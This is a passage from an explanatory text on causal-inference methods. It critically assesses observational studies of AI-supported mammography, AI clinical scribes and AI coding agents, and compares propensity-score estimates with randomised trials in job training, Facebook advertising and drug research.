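The propensity score treats all untagged examinations alike, although some are much more suspicious than others. Examinations suspicious enough to trigger the safety net made up 3.7% of the untagged ones in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The viewer did not cause this difference, because the AI rated all examinations whichever software the radiologists used, and the groups are too large for chance to explain it. The difference would make the estimated effect on detection too high, though adjusting for the reader set may have removed this bias, for instance if sites with more cancer also used the viewer more. A useful check would be to replace the yes-or-no tag in the propensity model with the AI's full suspicion score.

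Other errors probably make the estimate too low. A radiologist who noticed a suspicious area in the AI viewer and switched software to use the synchronised zoom would have moved a likely cancer into the control group. The control group also included cases read with some information from the AI. Radiologists who switched software for the untagged cases knew that the AI had not considered those cases normal, and may have looked at them more carefully.

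Eisemann and colleagues ran a placebo test, replacing the AI viewer with a treatment that could have no effect while keeping the confounding from the radiologists' reading behaviour. The average estimate was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This interval is too wide to support their conclusion that there was no residual confounding. A bias of 5.7% would bring the lower limit of the main result to zero, and a bias of 10% would reduce the estimate from 17.6% to about 7%. The test also covers only the behaviour that the analysts build into it, so a test built from reader sets and tags would not detect whether radiologists also sorted cases by how the images looked. The E-value calculated earlier for the lower limit, 1.30, means that fairly weak unmeasured confounding could also bring that limit to zero.

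The safety net provides evidence that does not depend on the weights. Radiologists in the AI group changed their assessment after 1,077 warnings, and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer. This is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with an estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The warnings can therefore account for most of the estimated gain, but probably not all. AI seems to have increased detection, though perhaps by somewhat less than 17.6%.

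How much women benefit is less clear. About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never become invasive. Detection of invasive cancers rose by only 7.8%, with an interval from −4.3% to 21.3%. Follow-up over the next two to three years should show whether fewer cancers appear between screenings, which would be better evidence of benefit.

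Vara funded the study and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the paper. Three of the authors are Vara employees with stock options, and five others are radiologists who took part in the study as Vara customers. These ties matter more than usual because the researchers changed the analysis after the study began, which gave them more choices. However, two researchers at the University of Lübeck carried out the statistical analysis, and the anonymised data and the code are public, so others can test different choices. The company's press release, *AI-Supported Mammography Revolutionizes Breast Cancer Detection* (2025), overstates the evidence. It calls the study proof of "real-world impact" and presents the 17.6% as the improvement that AI can bring.

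### An AI scribe and its volunteers

In PRAIM, the same radiologist often appears in both groups, but *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares different people. The University of Chicago's medical centre offered Abridge's AI scribe to all its outpatient physicians and advanced practice professionals (such as nurse practitioners) for three months from July 2024. The study compares 125 clinicians who volunteered and used the scribe with 478 who did not take part.

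The propensity score included 11 covariates:

- sex, years in practice, specialty, type of clinician and whether the clinic was in the hospital
- a score for how skilfully the clinician used the electronic health record
- time spent on notes, after-hours work, time taken to complete a visit's record, appointment length and number of appointments

The workflow measures came from the three months before the pilot and included earlier values of most outcomes. The groups differed most in skill with the record system, where volunteers averaged 4.8 and the others 3.7. Pearlman and colleagues then ran a weighted regression that adjusted for baseline characteristics a second time.

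| Outcome | Change in volunteers' median | Change in controls' median | Weighted estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in notes per appointment | −0.5 minutes | −0.2 minutes | −15.9% (−21.2 to −10.4), or 1.8 minutes |
| Total time in the record per appointment | −2.0 minutes | −0.4 minutes | −8.5% (−12.8 to −3.9), or 2.4 minutes |
| After-hours work per appointment | −0.5 minutes | −0.1 minutes | No significant difference |
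| Time taken to complete a visit's record | −7.1 hours | +0.8 hours | No significant difference |

The last row shows why a control group with a similar starting point is useful. Before the pilot, volunteers took a median of 24.4 hours to complete a visit's record, compared with 16.9 hours for the controls. Clinicians who have fallen behind with their notes have more reason to volunteer, and some would have caught up without a scribe. A simple comparison of the volunteers before and after would have credited the scribe with all 7.1 hours. Weighting compares the volunteers with controls who were equally far behind, and the difference is no longer significant. (Pearlman and colleagues attribute this to limited statistical power and high variability, which may also have played a part.)

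The weighted saving in note time, 1.8 minutes, is much larger than the change in the volunteers' median, possibly because a few clinicians saved a lot of time, which affects a mean more than a median. Median note time fell from 10.5 to 6.8 minutes among the quarter of volunteers who used the scribe most (in over 80% of their appointments), and did not change significantly among the quarter who used it least. But the heaviest users had also spent more time in the record than other volunteers beforehand, so their times had more room to fall, and this pattern is not clear evidence that more use produces more benefit.

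Volunteers used the scribe in a median of 41.6% of their appointments, so the estimate of 15.9% covers appointments with and without it. If the scribe saved no time when clinicians didn't use it, it must have saved about a third of the note time when they did. But clinicians presumably chose the appointments where they expected it to help, so using it for every patient might not save as much.

### What the scribe study's design leaves open

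Pearlman and colleagues say that they estimated the average effect in the entire population, because the scribe was available to everyone. Overlap weights do not estimate this. Only 21% of the clinicians were volunteers, so most propensity scores were low, and when e is small, e(1 − e) is close to e. The weighted population therefore resembles the volunteers:

| Characteristic | All 603 clinicians | Volunteers | Weighted population |
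|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced practice professionals | 19% | 6% | 8% |
| Women | 58% | 66% | 63% |
| Average skill with the record system | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

The estimate is closer to the effect on the treated than to the ATE. A hospital that wanted to give the scribe to everyone would need to know more about its effect on advanced practice professionals, but only eight of them used it.

After weighting, every SMD was below 0.01. Overlap weights from a logistic regression guarantee this, so it is not evidence that the score model was correct.

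The study also excluded clinicians who enrolled in the pilot but never used the scribe. If, for example, 25 of 150 enrolled clinicians never used it and their note times did not change, the average saving across all 150 would be about 13%, not 15.9%. A hospital that pays for a licence for everyone who enrols would need the lower figure. The exclusion may also have made the groups less comparable, because people who enrolled but found no time to start could be unusually busy, and equally busy people remained in the control group.

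Enthusiasm is the most obvious missing covariate. Pearlman and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be "early adopters" in ways that their data do not capture. Adjusting for earlier note time removes much of the influence of lasting traits, since a clinician who always writes quickly would also have done so in the spring. It doesn't account for changes that coincided with the pilot. A clinician who decided in July to spend less time on paperwork might have volunteered for the scribe and also started writing shorter notes. The weights also cannot balance trends, because they use a single three-month average for the earlier period.

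Software that writes notes can be expected to save note time, so users' enthusiasm probably does not explain all of the saving. The size of the saving is much less certain, and two kinds of later study suggest how much the estimate depends on the way researchers handle voluntary use.

### Comparing clinicians with their own past

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. They used difference-in-differences instead of propensity weights, with clinicians who had not adopted a scribe as the controls. This removes the influence of any trait that stays constant, including lasting enthusiasm.

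They also counted everyone who received access to a scribe as an adopter, even those who never used it. Their estimates therefore describe the effect of giving willing clinicians access, without dropping people for whom the tool went unused. The savings were smaller than in Chicago:

| | Pearlman and colleagues | Rotenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as treated | Volunteers who used the scribe | Everyone who received access |
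| Method | Overlap weights and regression | Change over time compared with non-adopters |
| Time on notes or documentation | −15.9% | −10.0% |
| Total time in the record | −8.5% | −3.0% |
| After-hours work | No significant change | No significant change |

The hospitals, scribes and units of time also differed, so the gap does not measure the bias in Chicago. But including people who barely used the scribe would lower the average. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, only 32% of adopters were known to have used the scribe for at least half their visits. This group saved 27 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, compared with 16 minutes for adopters overall.

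One of their additional analyses addresses enthusiasm by leaving out clinicians who never adopted a scribe and using as controls only those who adopted one later, in the months before they did so. Everyone compared was willing to use a scribe at some point, and the results were similar. This analysis is more convincing than adding another covariate to the Chicago score would be, because later adopters share whatever unrecorded traits lead people to want a scribe. Timing remains a problem, because if clinicians opt in just as their workload changes, a comparison with their own past will include part of that change in the scribe's estimated effect.

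### Comparing cases within the same clinician

Doctors in emergency departments, like those in PRAIM, can choose to use a tool for one patient and not for the next. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,344 encounters with 100 physicians at Stanford, who used a scribe in 18% of them. Patients seen with a scribe were younger and less seriously ill than the others, and physicians saw 30% of them by video, compared with 10% of the others.

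Physicians spent an average of 173 seconds of their shift on documentation when they used the scribe and 254 seconds when they did not. When the analysis adjusted for the physician, the patient's age, the urgency and number of diagnoses, and the area of the department, the difference was 73 seconds, or 28%. Differences in these recorded factors therefore explain only a small part of the raw gap of 81 seconds. The main concern is that physicians may have used the scribe for cases they could see would be simple in ways the records do not show.

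Preiksaitis and colleagues tested for confounding in two ways, one much more informative than the other. In the weaker test, they randomly shuffled each physician's record of which encounters had used the scribe, 200 times. The average difference fell to −0.8 seconds, which they consider inconsistent with confounding alone. But shuffling breaks any link between scribe use and the difficulty of the case. If the scribe saved no time and physicians simply used it for easy patients, the real records would still show a large difference and the shuffled ones would show none. The test can help detect chance findings and software errors, but not confounding.

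The better test used negative control outcomes, such as the time physicians spent ordering tests and treatments. A scribe does not do this work, but simpler cases should need less of it. The differences were mostly close to zero, which is some evidence that physicians did not just use the scribe for easy patients. This does not rule out selection on features that affect only the note, such as how clearly a patient tells their story. Preiksaitis and colleagues mention this possibility and describe their result as an association.

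Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied note-editing time across 14 emergency departments in another health system. When they compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's other notes, they found no clear saving. The median difference was +0.17 minutes, with an interval from −1.00 to 1.55. In the raw data, AI-assisted notes took 22 seconds less to edit than other notes, which seemed to contradict the Stanford result.

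The two results are compatible because the studies measured different work. Preiksaitis and colleagues counted all the time physicians spent on notes during their shifts. Kashiouris and colleagues counted only the time spent revising a note after the first draft. They left out the time clinicians took to write or dictate that draft, which is the work a scribe replaces. A scribe could save several minutes of writing without changing the time spent revising.

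## Studies that follow software developers over time

Researchers used emergency physicians' notes to observe each physician many times, both with and without a scribe. Software development provides even more observations of each person, because the systems that store code record who made each change and when, often for years.

Repeated measurement removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same. Suppose a developer merges 4 changes a week, an AI tool adds 1, and a deadline adds 2. Of 40 weeks, 10 have deadlines. The developer uses the tool in 8 of those 10 and in 12 of the other 30.

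- Weeks with the tool: 4 + 1 + (2 × 8 ÷ 20) = 5.8
- Weeks without it: 4 + (2 × 2 ÷ 20) = 4.2
- Difference: 1.6

If ambition adds 2 changes to every week, both averages rise by 2 and the difference is still 1.6. Comparing developers with themselves therefore removes the bias from ambition, even though nobody measured it. The estimate is still 0.6 above the true effect of 1, because deadlines tend to fall in the same weeks as tool use.

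### Difference-in-differences

A comparison of the same people before and after they take up a tool also credits the tool with everything else that changed in the meantime. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among people who did not take it up:

estimate = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

In the invented company, the future users merged 4.86 changes a week before the tool arrived and the others merged 2.69. Afterwards the users merged 6.43 and the others still merged 2.69. Subtracting the others' increase (0) from the users' increase (1.57) gives an estimate of 1.57, which equals the true ATT even if nobody recorded workload. The estimate would be the same if a simpler approval process had also let everyone merge 0.5 more changes a week, because the subtraction removes an increase that both groups share.

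The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, the users' average would have changed by as much as the non-users' average did. The two groups may still start at different levels after adjustment for the covariates, which weighting alone does not allow. The assumption fails if, for example, busy developers would have merged 1 more change a week in the second period anyway because their products were close to launch. Users' average output would then have risen by 300 ÷ 420 = 0.71 without the tool and non-users' by 100 ÷ 580 = 0.17, and the estimate would become 2.11.

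Propensity scores can correct this if the company recorded workload. In 2005 the economist Alberto Abadie proposed weighting the non-users before comparing the changes. With the ATT weights of 3 for busy non-users and 0.25 for the others, the non-users' average change is (300 × 1 + 120 × 0) ÷ 420 = 0.71, and the estimate returns to 1.57. The method then assumes parallel trends only among developers with the same recorded covariates. Matching each user with similar non-users serves the same purpose.

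A doubly robust version, from Sant'Anna and Zhao's *Doubly Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* (2018), combines the weights with a model that predicts how each developer's output would have changed without the tool. In large samples, the estimated ATT is right if either the propensity score model or the outcome model is right. *Doubly Robust Identification for Causal Panel Data Models* (2019) makes a similar argument for panel data (repeated records of the same units). Neither approach corrects for an unrecorded change that affected only the tool's users.

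Researchers usually check whether outcomes in the two groups moved in parallel before adoption. Like other placebo tests, this check can miss confounding. If a developer takes up the tool because a large project has just begun, the earlier months will look parallel even though the project itself could change the developer's later output.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If everyone's output grows by 10%, the company's users gain 0.49 changes a week and its non-users 0.27, so the trends are parallel in percentages but not in counts. Output varies greatly between developers, and most studies of developers compare percentage changes.

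### Heavy and light Copilot weeks

Heilman and colleagues followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. For each week, they counted each engineer's interactions with Copilot in the code editor (suggestions, prompts and acceptances). Their regression gave each engineer and each calendar week a separate baseline, and adjusted for the hours the engineer spent in code editors and web browsers.

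| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of weeks | Completed pull requests, compared with no use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | – |
| 1–41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42–164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

Because the regression holds hours fixed, the 40.5% is an efficiency effect. It could be right even if engineers completed no more pull requests in total, provided they spent the time saved on other work. The standard error is only 1.6 percentage points, but it reflects chance variation and does not account for confounding.

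The adjustment for hours may be weaker than it appears. In the same regression, an extra hour of coding is associated with only 2.2% more pull requests. The difference in pull requests between a week of heavy Copilot use and a week without Copilot is therefore as large as the regression would predict from 16 extra hours of coding. Either Copilot has a very large effect, or much of a week's productivity depends on things other than hours of coding.

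The measure of use is another concern because it depends on the type of work. Copilot offers suggestions as an engineer types, so a week of writing new code produces more interactions than a week of reading and debugging, even if the hours are equal. The week of writing would probably produce more pull requests even without Copilot.

Heilman and colleagues state that they must assume that, after these adjustments, nothing unobserved drives both Copilot use and output in the same week. They ran seven tests of other explanations.

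| Other explanation | Test | Result in the heaviest weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer was keen on AI in general that week | Replace the treatment with Copilot in Word, Teams and other office software | About +3% |
| The whole team had a deadline | Replace the outcome with teammates' pull requests | +1% to +2% |
| The engineer wrote more code and reviewed less | Replace the outcome with reviews given | Reviews also rose |
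| A productive spell lasted several weeks | Add Copilot use in the previous or following week | Near zero, or slightly negative |
| The engineer split work into smaller pieces | Count only pull requests that touch at least seven files | +70% |
| The work was easier | Leave out pull requests with only configuration or documentation files | +58% |
| The result depends on how use is measured | Count days of use instead of interactions | +54% |

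The test with teammates' output is the most persuasive, because a deadline shared by a team should raise everyone's output. The test with reviews is more ambiguous than Heilman and colleagues suggest. They read the rise in reviews as evidence that engineers did not simply move time from reviewing to writing. But an assistant that helps people write code should have little direct effect on how many of their colleagues' pull requests they review. The number of reviews is therefore close to a negative control outcome, and its rise may mean that heavy Copilot weeks were more intense than the recorded hours show. (Engineers could also have used time saved on writing to review more.)

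Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that none of their seven tests can detect an easy task or a burst of motivation that affects one engineer for one week. Suppose a clearly defined task raises an engineer's output by half, and 60% of heavy Copilot weeks include such a task, compared with 30% of weeks without Copilot. Even if Copilot had no effect, output would be 1.30 ÷ 1.15 = 1.13 times as high in the heavy weeks. After correcting for this difference, the estimated effect of 40.5% would fall to 24%.

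Murphy-Hill and colleagues made a similar comparison for two command-line agents, Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five or more days. This analysis does not adjust for hours worked. An engineer who takes two days off can use an agent on at most three weekdays and will probably merge less that week, so part of the increase may come from working more days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the pattern as an association, not a measure of the effect.

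### Finding a comparison group for adopters

For their main estimate, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compare engineers who used either agent between 5 and 11 January 2026, when use at Microsoft began to spread widely, with engineers who never used either one. They randomly divided the non-users into ten groups and fitted a statistical model of how the adopters' daily output moved with that of the ten groups over the preceding 461 days. They then used the model to predict the adopters' output for the next 115 days. This is a synthetic control, a combination of untreated series chosen to imitate the treated group. Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

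As a placebo test, they repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived on 6 October 2025. The estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. This is evidence that the adopters' output was not already growing faster than other engineers' in the autumn. Even a bias of 8.6% would leave almost two-thirds of the estimated 24.0% effect. But the test cannot detect bias from anything that began in January, such as new projects that gave some engineers both more to merge and a reason to try an agent.

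The choice of controls may also make the estimate too high. Engineers counted as controls only if they did not start using an agent later in the study. More active engineers were more likely to try one, so those whose coding work grew in February or March were probably more likely to be excluded. The remaining controls would then be the engineers whose work grew least.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, avoid part of this problem by taking controls from a year earlier. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records with Microsoft's data on Copilot use. Their main outcome is the number of commits, which are sets of code changes that a developer saves together. They paired each adopter with a developer who had made a similar number of commits over eleven weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week,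 one year before. They then measured how much each developer's output changed from his or her own earlier average.

Using controls from the past avoids contamination by private use of the same tool, but any other change on GitHub between the two years is counted as an effect of AI. The controls may still have used older tools, so the estimates for agents, whose controls date from 2024, measure what agents add to the autocomplete and chatbots of that year. Some selection also remains, because the controls include only people who never visibly adopted any of the tools, even later. This group probably overrepresents developers who were losing interest in public projects.

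In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) used whole projects as the unit of analysis. They studied 806 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They estimated propensity scores from six separate months of each project's activity, including its contributors, pull requests and releases, and matched the adopters with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor.

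The study's propensity score models had c-statistics between 0.83 and 0.91. The researchers call this strong performance, but it also means that adopters and non-adopters differed considerably and close matches were scarce. They looked for three controls per adopter, or 2,418 in all, so many of the 1,380 control projects must have been used more than once. Both groups may also have used other AI tools. Among the adopters, 382 showed possible signs of using one, mostly Copilot, so the study estimates what Cursor added to existing practice.

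### Bursts of work around adoption

People often take up a new tool when they start something new. To measure how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products without AI: Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features. The table compares them with autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and with interactive agents such as Claude Code, which write and edit code while the developer supervises.

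| Product | Rise in commits, first week | Rise in commits, weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 87% | 36% |
| Interactive agents | 259% | 109% |
| GitHub Pro | 137% | 14% |
| Docker | 413% | 23% |

The first-week figures are almost useless for estimating an effect, since the largest is for a product without AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore rely on weeks 21 to 30. Docker may itself help developers, so they treat its 23% as an upper limit on the remaining bias. Subtracting it from the estimate for interactive agents leaves 86%, still a very large effect.

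Demirer and colleagues do not make the same subtraction for autocomplete, where it matters more and would leave only 13%. GitHub Pro is arguably the better comparison, because they identified adopters of each product from subscriptions that started in 2022. Subtracting the 14% estimate for GitHub Pro from the 36% estimate for autocomplete leaves 22%, with an interval from about zero to 44%. Autocomplete may well have helped, but this evidence is much weaker than the small standard error on the 36% suggests.

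The Docker result also casts doubt on the early gains in the Cursor study. He, Miller and colleagues estimate that commits rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and that lines of code added rose by 281.3% and then 48.4%. They found no significant gain after that. Over the whole period, they estimate that commits rose by 2.6%, which is not significant, and lines added by 28.6%.

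He, Miller and colleagues suggest that developers experimented enthusiastically, became frustrated and gave up. Some of the early gain may not have been an effect of Cursor. He, Miller and colleagues dated the adoption of both Cursor and Docker by the appearance of a new configuration file, and did not require the control projects to be active in the month of adoption. If people tended to add the file during a burst of work, this design would produce a short-lived spike even if Cursor had no effect.

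Their evidence that people stopped using Cursor is that output stayed higher in months when someone edited the Cursor file. But editing the file is itself a sign of an active month. They also adjust for the size of the codebase in the same month, which could cause an error in the other direction. Cursor can make the codebase larger, so codebase size is partly a mediator, and adjusting for it could hide some of a lasting gain.

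The changes in the code lasted longer. Warnings from a program that scans for likely faults rose by 30.3%, and cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 41.6%. Both measures are totals for the whole project, so a burst of new code can keep them high long after it ends. In a second model, which adjusts more for project size and past complexity, the estimated increase in complexity is about 9% and the effect on warnings is not significant. He, Miller and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel Cursor's effect on speed, so rising complexity probably does not explain the fading gain by itself.

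### From commits to finished software

Demirer and colleagues' main figures are cumulative gains in commits of 40%, 140% and 180% for three generations of tool. The last generation consists of autonomous agents, which complete a task without supervision and submit the result. Their commits equalled 34% of a developer's earlier output. Estimating this share requires no control group, because there would be no agent commits without the agent. The three effects add up to 36 + 109 + 34 = 179%. No group of developers showed a gain of 180%, since the estimate for autocomplete comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

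The gains shrink as the outcome gets closer to finished software. The cumulative gain is about 50% for the number of projects a developer works on and 30% for releases, the versions a project publishes for its users.

| Outcome, weeks 21–30 | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +183% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +22% |
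| Projects | +14% | +26% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +12% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. If an agent doubles the amount of code but people still have to review it and decide what to publish, the number of releases will not double. They fitted a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and found that the two are poor substitutes for each other. App store figures are consistent with this. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

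Docker's effects also mostly shrink towards the bottom of the table, so something other than a bottleneck could explain the pattern. For releases, the gap between interactive agents and Docker is only 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that agents lead to more commits is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they lead to more releases.

The percentages also depend on how the study averages them. Demirer and colleagues give every developer's percentage change equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. In their data, interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives an increase of roughly 70% in total commits,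 compared with 109% when every developer counts equally. A company that wants to know how much more code its whole staff will write needs the output-weighted figure.

### What each study assumes about selection

All four studies control for stable differences between people or projects, but each relies on a different assumption about what else changed when tool use changed.

| Study | Comparison | Main estimate | What would bias it |
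|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman and colleagues | The same engineer in different weeks | +40.5% pull requests at equal hours | Easier tasks or higher motivation in heavy Copilot weeks |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Adopters and a prediction based on engineers who never adopted | +24.0% pull requests | New work that reached adopters in January, or controls whose work was growing unusually slowly |
| Demirer and colleagues | Adopters and similar developers a year earlier | +109% commits for interactive agents | A lasting rise in activity that began with adoption, or other changes between the two years |
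| He, Miller and colleagues | Matched projects | +2.6% commits, not significant | A new phase of the project that began with adoption |

Most of these biases would make the tool look better than it is, because people have more reason to use a coding tool when they have more code to write. The comparison between different weeks for the same engineer is the most vulnerable to short bursts of work, because engineers decide each week how much to use Copilot. The later weeks in Demirer and colleagues' study are less vulnerable, because a burst would have to last five months to affect them. But starting a new job or a long project at the time of adoption could still cause a lasting rise in a developer's output.

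### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of outcome. In Demirer and colleagues' study, the same method gives a 741% increase in lines of code and a 20% increase in releases for interactive agents. Comparing Heilman and colleagues' 40.5% with a 109% rise in commits is therefore weak evidence of which tool is better. The comparable figure for pull requests is 65%, but even that gives more weight to less active developers.

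The tools themselves probably matter too. Demirer and colleagues followed fixed groups of early users, so changes in who was adopting cannot explain differences between them. Claude Code users' gains rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. Newer models may also help explain why Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no clear fading. Their estimates were for 2026 (29.4% for February and 20.0% for March and April, with widely overlapping intervals), whereas most of the Cursor projects had adopted the tool between August 2024 and March 2025.

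Rankings of tools are less trustworthy. Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits rose by 199% with Claude Code and by 43% with GitHub's interactive agent. The order was reversed at Microsoft, where engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks with Claude Code. The two GitHub products are not identical, but a reversal this large suggests that the people and tasks matter at least as much as the tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two agents for different work, and that Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's way of working better.

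The studies also measure gains from different starting points. Heilman and colleagues compare weeks when an engineer used Copilot heavily with weeks when the same engineer did not use it. The engineers in the command-line study already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24.0% comes on top of whatever effect Copilot already had. The two estimates would therefore measure different effects even if both were right.

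Everyone who wrote the two Microsoft studies works for the company, which sells Copilot and owns GitHub. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped their questions and interpretation. Demirer and colleagues work at MIT and the Wharton School but relied partly on confidential Microsoft data. He, Miller and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University, received some funding from Google, which also sells AI tools, and published their data and code. Theirs is the only one of the four studies without Microsoft staff or internal data, and the only one to find no lasting gain in output. This is only weak evidence of bias, because their study also differs in its tool, its unit of analysis and its treatment of the first month.

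## How weighted estimates compare with randomised trials

The four studies of software developers disagree, and nobody knows the true effects they were trying to estimate. In other fields, researchers can check the methods against a randomised trial that has already measured the effect. They set aside the trial's control group, estimate the same effect using people who were not randomised, and compare the result with the trial's. The gap between the two reflects the method's error, but also chance and differences between the studies.

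### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known test of this kind in 1986. The National Supported Work programme had offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, and a lottery decided who took part. In the trial, the programme raised men's later annual earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the randomised controls with men from two national surveys and tried to reproduce that figure with the statistical methods of the time, mainly regression and models of who joins a programme. The estimates varied widely and many were large and negative, so an evaluator without the trial could have concluded that the training lowered earnings.

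The comparison was hard because the men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. LaLonde also did not use propensity scores, which were then very new.

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies*, applied propensity scores to the same data. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the trial showed a gain of $1,794. They grouped and matched men by score and dropped survey members who did not resemble any participant. Their estimates came close to the trial's, and they concluded that propensity score methods succeed.

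Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied in 2005 that this success depended on which men were included in the sample. Requiring data on 1974 earnings had removed 38% of LaLonde's treated group. When Smith and Todd applied similar methods to the original sample, or changed the covariates, the estimates again often differed from the trial's result. Matching combined with difference-in-differences did better, probably because it removed lasting differences between the groups, such as different local labour markets.

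In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu repeated the exercise with modern methods, including weighting and doubly robust estimation. After they trimmed the sample to improve overlap, the methods mostly agreed with one another. Whether they agreed with the trial depended on the data:

- With Dehejia and Wahba's men and controls from the larger survey, the estimates centred on the trial's figure for the trimmed sample, $1,911.
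- With the same men and controls from the other survey, the estimates were all negative, against a trial figure of $306. The standard errors were too large to rule out chance.
- With LaLonde's original men, for whom 1974 earnings are missing, most estimates were negative and did not match the trial.

Even the first result may be partly luck. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test on 1975 earnings, which the training could not have affected, and every method found a large negative effect. The test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the covariates, so failing it does not prove that the main estimate is wrong. But the estimates for different kinds of participant also suggest that errors cancelled out in the average. In the trial data, the estimated effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With survey controls and no trimming, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, although the average was about right.

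### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde's comparison groups came from different surveys and a different population. In advertising, people who see an advertisement and people who do not come from the same population, and the platform has far more data on them than LaLonde had on his groups. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook. An earlier comparison had used 15. Each experiment withheld an advertisement from a random control group. To imitate an ordinary campaign, the researchers ignored this group and compared people who saw the advertisement with people who were eligible to see it but did not.

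Both methods adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how each person would respond. One grouped people into 100 bands by propensity score. The other was a doubly robust method with machine-learned models and cross-fitting. The table shows the median "lift", the percentage by which the advertisement raised the outcome among people who saw it.

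| Outcome | Randomised experiments | Propensity score bands | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Both methods usually did better than a plain comparison, but they left much of the bias in place. The score bands removed at least four-fifths of the bias for only 8% to 15% of the outcomes, depending on their type, and the doubly robust method did so for 20% to 42%.

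Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure to the data, not the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advertisement, and the information that decides the auction changes from moment to moment. The company does not keep most of this information, so no method can adjust for it afterwards. The errors were smaller in campaigns aimed at new customers than at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when few people would have bought without the advertisement, and when many eligible people had not seen it. Even in these cases, the average error remained high.

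### Drug trials and insurance records

Results in medicine are more encouraging. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, used records from American health insurers to imitate 32 drug trials. The team copied each trial's rules on eligibility, treatment and outcome, then matched patients on propensity scores built from more than 100 characteristics (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). The team registered every protocol before looking at the results.

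The correlation between the trials' estimates and the database estimates was 0.82. In 75% of the pairs, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records allowed the team to copy closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. The team made this split after the main analysis and had chosen all 32 trials because they looked feasible to copy, so 0.93 describes favourable conditions.

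Many of the failures occurred because the analysis of insurance records addressed a different question from the trial. In some lung-disease trials, for instance, patients had to stop a drug they were already taking, which ordinary patients rarely do when they start a new one. Other failures look like confounding. The SAVOR-TIMI trial compared a diabetes drug with a placebo and found no difference in cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.00). Insurance records contain no placebo group, so the team compared the drug with an older one instead and got a hazard ratio of 0.81. The slides of the Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) describe a general weakness of such comparisons, which is that patients on an expensive new drug may be better off than patients on a cheap old one in ways that insurers do not record.

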